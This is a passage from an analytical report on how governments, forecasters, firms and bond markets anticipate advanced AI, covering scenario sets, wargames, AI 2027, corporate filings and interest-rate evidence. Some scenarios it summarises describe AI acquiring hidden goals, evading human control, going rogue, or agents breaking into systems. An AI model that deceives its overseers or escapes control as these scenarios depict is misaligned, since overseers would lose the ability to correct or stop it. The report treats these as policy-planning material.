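The first option has the highest expected score when the chance of fast progress is below 25%, the second between 25% and 60%, and the third above 60%. A minister who puts the chance at 5% expects 9.5 points from planning only for slow progress and 7.9 from keeping her options open. Under the regret rule she would still keep them open, because the rule ignores how likely each future is. The rule is therefore attractive when experts can't agree on the odds, but using it when they do agree is wasteful.

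The answer also depends on the scores. If the ministry built the payment system badly, keeping options open might score only 1 under fast progress. The largest regret for that option would then be 9, and full commitment would become the safer choice. Officials who want a particular answer can get it by adjusting a few numbers, so a ministry that uses this method should show its scores to someone who disagrees with them.

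### From stalled progress to superintelligence

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, appeared in 2026. They combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, which gives 30 possible futures, and selected five:

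- AI Stall. AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026, but it has become more reliable and almost everyone uses it.
- Precarious Precipice. AI beats people at many computer tasks and stops just short of AGI, and experts can't tell whether it is about to speed up.
- Hypercompetition. Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- Hyperpower. One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
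- Rogue ASI. Nobody controls it.

Three of the five scenarios feature superintelligence by 2030, but this is very little evidence of what Canadian intelligence officials expect. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sent participants the scenarios in a background paper before the workshop, and they deliberately favoured extreme cases because they believed governments neglect them.

The scenarios left out the case in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there for a while. Their writers thought AGI would be a brief stage, because its owner could immediately run many fast copies of it and use them to build something better. The American security practitioners surveyed a year later typically expected that stage to last for years. An official who agrees with the practitioners has no scenario here for those years, when software could do nearly all office work but could not outwit a government.

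Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030. They included two scenarios in which people do control one because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. These two may be the most useful of their five scenarios for an official who sees AI safety as a purely technical problem. In Hypercompetition, rival owners may fight a catastrophic war even though every system obeys its operator. In Hyperpower, a small faction could use an obedient superintelligence to rule permanently.

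The Rogue ASI scenario is harder to learn from. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that it is probably too late to stop a rogue system once it can outthink humanity, so prevention looks far better than any response. Officials who doubt this assumption can also doubt the conclusion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also sketch a last-ditch plan for the early stages, which includes isolating or destroying the data centre, shutting down much of the internet, and keeping analogue backups so that society can function without it.

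In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a more cautious set of scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and a wider OECD expert group reviewed the results. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper mostly describes what AI systems could do, with less detail on their effects on jobs or security. For each scenario, it scores AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, where 5 means roughly human level.

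In the OECD's fourth scenario, where progress accelerates, AI scores 5 on all seven non-robotic abilities and 4 on the two robotic ones. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the label AGI for a variant that scores 5 on everything, and superintelligence for one that exceeds 5 on the seven non-robotic abilities. But AGI is more often defined in terms of intellectual work, so many readers would say the main scenario already contains it. A briefing that treated AGI as only a footnote to the scenario would therefore mislead ministers.

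The OECD's evidence ended in October 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date. Hobbs and colleagues project that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate will reach 24 days by mid-2030 if it keeps doubling every seven months. The Government Office for Science reports that this length had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. At the same doubling rate, it would then reach 24 days in mid-2028 if a day means eight working hours, or in mid-2029 if it means twenty-four. The stalling scenario now looks even less accurate because AI did not stay at its late-2025 level, although Hobbs and colleagues point out that progress could still stop later.

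### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The British government finished its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five futures and reports how members of the public saw them. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large laboratory launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The scenario at the other end of the range is "AI Disappoints". The office replaced all five scenarios fourteen months after publication.

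For the second set, published on 15 June 2026, the office worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the UK government's technology department. It rewrote every scenario but kept most of the uncertainties. The main change was to separate job losses from AI use, since a firm can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of the resulting six uncertainties. A high score for security means AI stays under control and criminals gain little from it, and a high score for access means many companies and countries have the best systems.

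| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Jobs displaced | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The middle two scenarios are probably the most useful to a finance ministry. AI is equally capable in both, able to do most tasks that a remote worker can do, so comparing them shows how much depends on things other than the technology. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate the jobs, only half of the displaced workers find new work, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Most of the profits go abroad, tax revenue from wages falls,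 and welfare spending rises.

Take-Off goes much further, with leading systems that outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the American government and American companies controls these systems, and Britain gets access months later. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and works to avoid human control, but its operators dismiss warnings because they are racing China. Economic growth returns to post-war boom levels, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The system plainly qualifies as AGI, though the scenario doesn't depend on the term.

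The table also shows that the only scenario with very capable AI has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a department can't use this set to tell which of its problems would come from capable AI and which from AI that nobody controls. The Canadian set is better for that because it includes obedient superintelligences.

None of the Government Office for Science's scenarios combines very capable AI with little use by organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this combination for some time. The two scenarios with adoption scores of 3 or less also have the lowest capability score. The Office concedes that high capability and low adoption could occur together, with fewer job losses as a result, but planners who want to prepare for that future would have to write the scenario themselves.

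The office also ruled out a complete stall in AI progress. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. The Canadian and OECD sets both include a scenario in which progress more or less stops, though Cass-Beggs and da Mota call theirs highly unrealistic and use it as a lower limit. These examples suggest that by 2026 official scenario writers had become less willing to plan for AI that stops improving.

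### Why the sets contain no probabilities

None of these sets gives the likelihood of its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues say the uncertainty is too great, and the Government Office for Science treats the question as outside its scope. Omitting likelihoods also makes practical sense. If a minister hears that Take-Off has a 7% chance, the meeting may turn into an argument about that figure instead of a discussion of what the department would do.

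Scenario reports still include opinions on how AI might develop. The experts interviewed for the OECD mostly described levels of AI in 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, although all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that AGI or superintelligence could conceivably arrive within one or two years. These opinions give readers a rough ranking of the scenarios but no numbers that anyone could later check.

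Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that the exact probability hardly matters. Even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, they say, the consequences would be so large that it would be irresponsible for a government to have no plan. This argument depends on how bad it would be to be caught unprepared. For the invented ministry, planning only for slow progress scored best when fast progress had a 5% chance. To reverse that, the ministry would have to score being caught unprepared at less than −32, rather than 0, on a scale where the best result is 10. Someone who thinks that superintelligence could end civilisation will readily accept such a score, but someone who has mass unemployment in mind may not.

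Like other arguments for precaution, this one is stronger for preparations that require little sacrifice than for those that require a lot. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. A 5% chance of arrival isn't enough to judge whether this restriction would be worth the benefits given up, which also depends on how likely disaster is once such a system exists and whether the restriction would work.

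Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters could make probabilities more useful by giving conditional estimates, such as the chance of AGI by 2032 with and without an agreement between the United States and China to limit training.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the forecasts themselves. Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so there is little evidence for calibrating new ones. Leading tests of AI often become useless within two years because AI models reach the top score. A handful of forecasting models that extrapolate from computing power shape many people's expectations, and Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test these as rigorously as economists and climate scientists test their own models. They add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The British scenarios are updated even less often,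 with almost three years between the first set and the second.

### Recommendations and their effect on decisions

On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, national security bodies, universities, industry and civil society met in the United States Capitol to discuss AGI. Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is mainly an account of the discussion, followed by policy options. The meeting did not produce scenarios. The Future of Life Institute paid for the report and was a partner in the event, which probably influenced who came and which risks they discussed.

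Speakers could not agree on what AGI is. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that leaves governments unable to tell what is true, and a third as a system that automates the work of automation. They also disagreed about dates. They agreed more readily on what they called no-regrets actions, which would be worth taking whatever happened. The federation's options include:

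- government teams that can test advanced AI independently
- regular wargames about misuse, loss of control and escalation between states
- secure channels through which companies can report incidents
- a central office for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from across the American government
- closer coordination with allies, especially those that make chips and the equipment for them

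"No regrets" slightly exaggerates. In the invented example, even keeping options open led to some regret in two of the three futures, because the ministry paid for a system that was either unnecessary or inadequate. A new central office takes money and experienced staff from other work, so its supporters would do better to call it a low-regret option and say how much money and staff it would need.

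The Washington participants were wary of a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI and doubted that a government could run one well. They pointed out that the original project was secret and under government control, whereas private companies do most AI research, and much of it is international. In their Canadian report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more open to state control. They suggest that governments consider bringing AI companies under democratic control before those companies build a superintelligence and can overpower the state.

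All four 2026 documents carry disclaimers. The British scenarios are "not a statement of policy", so publishing Take-Off doesn't show that the British government expects a rogue AI. The Canadian and OECD papers give their writers' opinions, and the federation's document lists options without implying that any participant supports them. None of the four was itself tied to a budget or a particular decision.

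The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have tested policies against the 2023 scenarios, and that demand for them is steady. The OECD paper fed into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. But a department can test a policy against five scenarios and leave it unchanged. To show that a test had an effect, one would need to compare the policy before and after it. Laws, directives and budgets are better evidence of what a government has decided.

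Publication at least makes a subject respectable. The British document, which has a foreword by the chief scientific adviser, states that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. A civil servant who wants to raise loss of control over AI in a planning meeting can now cite her own government rather than a campaign group.

### Exercises played by officials and executives

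Simulation exercises require officials to make decisions about scenarios, such as a rogue AI, that they could otherwise read about and put aside. They usually have too little time and face objections from colleagues.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running exercises on advanced AI. Researchers with links to Cambridge and other universities developed it, and the organisers offer it as training for current and future decision-makers. Teams play governments and leading AI companies. In each round they choose which research to fund and which policies to adopt, and the facilitators work out what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last.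 Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

These findings come from the experience of the facilitators, some of whom designed the game. They are good evidence of what tends to happen in Intelligence Rising, but they can't show how much the players changed their minds. To measure that, researchers would have to question players before and after the game, along with similar people who hadn't played.

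RAND's "Day After" exercises use a design that its researchers applied to nuclear crises in the 1990s. Participants first respond to a crisis set some years in the future. They then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to avoid the crisis or handle it better. This discussion is the main purpose of the exercise, since nobody expects the crisis to unfold exactly as written.

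RAND has since adapted the method to AGI. In one exercise, Robot Insurgency, participants play senior American officials who meet after AI agents have attacked digital systems. They have to respond before they know who, if anyone, is directing the agents. If a foreign government is responsible, the officials may consider retaliation, but if nobody is in control, they may need that government's help. Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem during the break-in of July 2026.

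The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, runs exercises based on its own scenario, AI 2027. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading AI company and the leadership of China, and somebody plays the AI systems. Whoever plays the AI systems has an enormous influence on the result. The game may well end in catastrophe if that player decides that the AI secretly resists its makers, but probably won't if the AI is a loyal assistant, and no one at the table knows which is more realistic.

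The outcome of a game isn't a forecast. If 30 out of 40 games end in an uncontrolled race between the United States and China, it doesn't follow that the real-world chance of such a race is 75%. The games all have the same rules, and a rule that let each side inspect the other's data centres might halve the number of races. The players have also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, know that nobody will die if they are reckless, and have an afternoon for decisions that would take a real government months. Playing another 40 games of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often these games end in a race, but it wouldn't make that estimate a better guide to what governments would do.

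Organisers could learn more by varying the rules between groups. If they gave a randomly chosen half of the groups a way to verify agreements, and those groups raced less than the others, they would have evidence that verification affects how people behave in the game. The result might not hold outside the game, but it would concern something governments could change.

Exercises are better at exposing gaps than at predicting events. For example, a group that has to shut down a data centre by five o'clock soon discovers that nobody knows who has the legal power to order it, which is useful to learn even if the scenario is far-fetched. The participants at the Capitol wanted more wargames so that officials could practise and find weaknesses in their institutions before a real crisis.

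### AI 2027

AI 2027 is probably the best-known scenario about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. During 2027 the company's AI takes over first the programming and then the research needed to build better AI, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small group of people with immense power.

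The official scenario sets describe the world in 2030, whereas AI 2027 describes the events leading up to then. This makes it far easier to remember and to argue with, but also much less likely to come true as written. Each added detail can only lower a story's probability, even though readers often find detailed stories more believable than vague ones. The writers knew this, and Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI when the scenario came out was 2028.

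AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Later exercises start from its scenario, so treating their results as confirmation would be circular. If a group playing in 2026 ends up in the same race as OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, the players may simply be following the scenario they were given.

The scenario quickly reached people in power. Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also cite it as an example of a scenario study in the report on their workshop with the Privy Council Office. Neither fact shows that it changed a policy. Vance could have concluded from it that America should slow down, that America should speed up to beat China, or that the story was implausible.

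Sarma and colleagues list this kind of influence among the problems of AGI forecasting, because a prediction can affect what it predicts. A president who reads a scenario in which China steals America's best model and races ahead may order a crash programme that starts the race. He may also tighten security and prevent the theft, and a sceptic will then say that the scenario was wrong.

AI 2027 is specific enough to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. On quantitative measures, AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were about on schedule. At 65% of the pace, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, but much of the scenario depends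 on AI speeding up its own development, which had hardly begun in 2025.

The grade is respectable for such an aggressive scenario. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have done far worse. But the grade covers only the first and least unusual part of the story, in which AI agents get better at ordinary tasks and companies spend more on data centres. A good score on that part is weak evidence for what comes later, such as an AI that hides its goals and outmanoeuvres governments. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, including those that called for judgement. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations test influential forecasts. In a fair test of this one, the graders would set their criteria for 2026 and 2027 before looking at the results.

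## Company records and asset prices

A company that signs a long contract or a pension fund that buys a 30-year bond can lose a lot of money if it misjudges how fast AI will advance, while players in a simulation exercise lose nothing. Such commitments should therefore be better evidence of what firms and investors believe than their survey answers are. But they are hard to interpret, because people sign contracts and buy bonds for many reasons besides their views on AI.

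### Risk statements in annual reports

Public companies in the United States must describe the most significant risks to their business or shares in the 10-K, an annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning" and "AGI" (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

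To find out which risks the companies had in mind, the researchers read 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. Ten were the largest listed technology firms, 20 were chosen at random, and 20 had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without mentioning it in the description of their business. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence. They agreed in 82% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

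Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, followed by competition. Many also mentioned cyberattacks, fraud or biased software. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, risks from several AI systems interacting, or jobs lost to AI. The ten technology firms among them included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind is openly trying to build AGI.

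These reports reveal little about what companies expect, as their omission of job losses shows. Many executives told surveys that AI would reduce their staff, but a smaller wage bill benefits shareholders, so it doesn't belong in a list of risks to them. Human extinction doesn't fit the list either, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, which extinction would make impossible.

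Lawyers also have reasons to keep the statements vague. A general warning that AI may harm the business has almost no downside, and it helps the company if an investor later claims that it hid the danger. A detailed description of a model's weaknesses could help the investor by showing that the company knew about them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found generic wording in all three groups of companies, and technology firms tended to blame AI's dangers on other people's misuse. The SEC had also been warning companies about misleading statements on AI, so part of the rise to 43% may reflect fear of the regulator. Earlier research on climate and cybersecurity found that companies disclosed more after regulators pressed them to.

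The hand-coded sample is also small. If one company in twenty discussed dangerous capabilities, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time. The reports cover 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and filed no 10-Ks.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurers have a more direct interest in the size of a risk than most companies do, because they pay when it happens. An insurer that excludes AI-related losses from its liability policies may be worried about advanced AI, but it may also have simpler motives. It may lack the past claims it needs to set a premium, or fear that thousands of customers will use the same faulty model and all claim in the same month, which existing chatbots could cause.

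Liability policies usually last a year, so an insurer's decision to cover or exclude AI need not reflect whether it expects AGI in 2031. Policy wording that singled out losses from AI agents acting outside their operator's control would be more informative, and a price for covering those losses would be even more so.

### Shell's energy scenarios

The oil company Shell has published scenarios that give AI a large role. Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) describes three futures:

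- Surge. AI makes workers more productive and starts a new wave of economic growth.
- Archipelagos. Countries worry about their borders, resources and trade, which holds technology back.
- Horizon. The world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050 and limits warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

Shell's presentation *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025) describes three futures. Shell developed one of them, Horizon, by working backwards from a climate goal, while the other two explore where present trends might lead. In Surge, one of those two, governments set aside their concerns about hardware and data security because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same three futures and says that Surge reflects AI's "transformative potential".

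Shell seems to use "transformative" to mean much less than an industrial revolution. Nieboer, in *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario*, puts the boost to the world economy at about 15%. An economy growing at 3% a year gains that much in under five years. At 30% a year, the usual benchmark for explosive growth, it takes about six months. Shell's Surge scenario therefore describes good but ordinary growth, closer to the British government's Augmented Growth scenario than to its Take-Off scenario.

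An energy company also has an obvious reason to study a future in which data centres need a lot of energy. Shell describes its scenarios as "one of many variables" in its strategy, so an outsider can't tell which investments, if any, the Surge scenario has changed.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a commercial contract that tied their rights to AGI. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could sell programmers access to its models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Both arrangements were to last until AGI, which the contract reportedly defined by profit. OpenAI would declare when AGI had been reached, ending Microsoft's exclusive rights.

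The companies revised the terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to OpenAI's best work. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier deal had forbidden, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to stay within a limit on computing power.

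On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a statement that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the clause. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the statement in his history of the clause. The later terms in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, with some rights through 2032 even after it | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
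| Access to OpenAI's models for programmers | Through Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud provider |
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, and Microsoft pays OpenAI nothing |

The October terms are fairly good evidence that Microsoft's negotiators did not dismiss AGI, because they bargained for rights to models built after it. But the negotiators weren't necessarily expecting AGI soon, since lawyers routinely provide for unlikely events when a lot of money is at stake.

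The clause's disappearance is harder to interpret. The companies may have thought AGI too remote to matter, or so close that neither wanted to depend on a panel's verdict. Or they may have preferred a fixed date to an event that experts can't agree how to recognise. A licence that ends in 2032 fits the security practitioners' median date for AGI, also 2032, as well as it fits the LEAP experts' date of 2050.

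### Spending on data centres

Ordinary demand can justify huge spending on data centres, so such spending is not necessarily a bet on transformative AI. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion, expects the equipment to last five years and wants a return of 10% a year. It earns that return if customers pay about $2.6 billion a year more than the running costs. A company that expects that much business from programmers and call centres should build the data centre, even if its directors believe AGI will never exist.

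Now suppose the company expects only $2 billion a year. That income is worth about $7.6 billion today, which leaves a loss of $2.4 billion. The company might still build if it saw a 5% chance that AI would transform the economy and the data centre would then earn an extra $48 billion in today's money. An outsider who sees a $10 billion data centre can't tell which calculation the directors made.

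Companies also have a defensive motive to invest in AI. In their annual reports, big technology firms say they need to make large and uncertain investments to stay ahead in AI. A director who doubts the boom may still approve the spending because losing customers to a rival would be worse.

Economists have tried to infer growth expectations from companies' spending on AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises a paper by Wachter and Wachter from the same year, which combines technology firms' investment with industry forecasts and infers high expected growth for the whole economy, with large uncertainty. The inference is reliable only if the model's assumption about why the firms are spending is correct. Assets that last longer than chips would be better evidence, because a company that signs a thirty-year electricity contract needs to expect demand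 well after its first chips are obsolete. Even then, it may expect only steady demand for chatbots.

### Why fast growth or extinction should raise interest rates

Interest rates on government bonds don't depend on how any one AI company performs, so they may better reflect the economy that investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher.

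Interest rates should rise if most people expect AI to bring either rapid economic growth or extinction, because both expectations discourage saving. Someone who expects to be five times richer in fifteen years has little reason to save today and would rather borrow and spend some of the money now. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by then also has little reason to save. When fewer people save, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more interest.

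A standard formula in economics captures the argument:

r = δ + h + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- δ is impatience, or how strongly people prefer spending this year to spending next year.
- h is the yearly risk of extinction.
- θ is people's dislike of uneven consumption. The higher it is, the less they value extra money in years when they will already be rich.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

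With δ at 1%, no risk of extinction, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, a level no rich country has come close to in normal times. If investors instead see a 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth, expected growth is 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%), and the formula gives a rate of about 3.8%.

That last figure ignores uncertainty, which matters a great deal for long bonds. Chow and colleagues also give a fuller formula that includes it, in which greater uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate. The rate falls because people put more weight on futures in which they are poor, when they will need their savings most.

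Suppose that growth will be either 2% or 10% permanently, starting now, and investors put a 10% chance on the faster rate. A one-year bond yields about 3.8%, as before, but a ten-year bond yields only 3.6% and a thirty-year bond 3.3%. If growth is fast, investors will be so rich in thirty years that a payment then is worth almost nothing to them, but they see a 90% chance that they will value it as much as ever. Even if growth in the fast case were infinite, the thirty-year bond would lose only a tenth of its value, which adds 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds the same amount.

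This weakens the best-known version of the argument. In an online essay in January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are good evidence that investors think the chance of transformative AI is below 50%, since a 50% chance of infinite growth or extinction would add about 2.3 percentage points to a 30-year yield. But they are poor evidence against investors giving it a 10% chance, which would add only about a third of a point and be easy to miss.

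### Evidence on growth and interest rates

The formula is useful only if growth moves interest rates in practice, and earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame much of this on measurement. Most bonds pay a fixed sum, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation to get the real rate. Many had estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is misleading after a sudden price shock. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of government default risk.

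In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the following ten to twenty years. The economists call this evidence suggestive, partly because the periods overlap. A ten-year period starting in 2001 shares nine years with one starting in 2002, so decades of data contain only a few separate tests. They found further support in surveys of expected growth and in sudden changes in growth expectations that followed important patents.

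None of these countries has grown at anything like 30% a year, so the argument extends evidence about small differences in growth to an enormous one. It may still hold, since the reasoning about saving doesn't depend on the scale. But Chow and colleagues name two cases in which it would fail for growth, though not for extinction. In the first, people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, so getting richer together gives them no reason to save less. In the second, AI keeps inventing things worth buying, so an extra dollar remains valuable however rich people are. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a similar objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

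They also explain why share prices are a worse guide to beliefs about AI than interest rates. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices. A booming stock market could therefore accompany almost any belief about AI.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on many things, including wars and pensions, so changes in rates within a few weeks of a major AI release are easier to connect with AI than the level of rates is. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at its current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up.

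Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, though on the simplest version of the theory, good news about AI should raise them. For some bonds the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted about six weeks. The fall typically began ten to fifteen trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outside experts tested some of these models early.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the drop. They picked 30 random dates, with as many in each year as there were releases, measured how yields changed around those dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. They also grouped the releases by how the Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive changed. The table gives the probability of finding changes at least as large if releases had no effect on bonds, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond.

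| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 after which forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 after which forecasters expected AI later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields therefore fell mainly around releases that seemed to bring good news about progress. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about how companies time their releases, gave less clear results. For the 17 good-news releases, the probabilities were 3% for the shorter period and 12% for the longer one.

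Yields did not rise after the disappointing releases, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really disappointing. The average forecast on a different Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly even after them. However, nearly all of that rise came from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and had little room to rise further.

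Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, some only a day or two apart, so the same few weeks of bond trading often count towards several releases. The economists used a regression to separate the releases' effects, but this works best if every release has the same effect. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which sent investors rushing into government bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out any one date gives similar results, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes the results statistically insignificant.

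The effects are also too large to be explained by gloomier growth expectations alone. If they were, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming θ is 2. Over 30 releases that comes to about 1.5 points, more than half the growth that economists usually expect from the American economy. No published forecasts moved that much, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

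One alternative explanation is that investors came to see extinction, or an age of limitless plenty, as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. If money became worthless in some future, both kinds of bond would too, so a change in the chance of that future would not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds lasting nine years or more, so beliefs about extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have expected lower inflation.

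Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that news about AI affects the bond market. A drop of a tenth of a point could come from investors who expect AI to hold down wages and prices a little over the next decade, a much smaller effect than an industrial revolution.

### Unequal gains and extra saving

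Several economists have since offered reasons why yields might fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. The most important is that the gains may go to a small group. If AI doubled the incomes of large shareholders and threatened everyone else's jobs, average income would rise, but most savers would expect to be poorer and buy more safe bonds, which would lower the interest rate. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%.

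Chow and colleagues considered unequal incomes and found that faster growth still raises rates in the standard models. But their simplest case assumes that the risks to each person's income don't change as the economy grows, while Maresca's result depends on AI changing those risks. The dispute is therefore more about who will own the gains from AI than about interest rates. An earlier paper by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion, that rates rise as people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives.

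Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their owner can run in full, and rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This pattern would fit the idea of unequal gains, since closed models probably concentrate profits in fewer hands. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two kinds of model come from different companies and differ in other ways.

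Ricardo Caballero proposes a related explanation. Rich households save a larger fraction of what they have, so if an AI boom makes them richer, total saving rises and interest rates fall. This theory doesn't require anyone to expect a poorer future. It does require shareholders to get richer when a model is released, but Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual rise in either the S&P 500 or shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the releases. The gains might instead have gone to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly.

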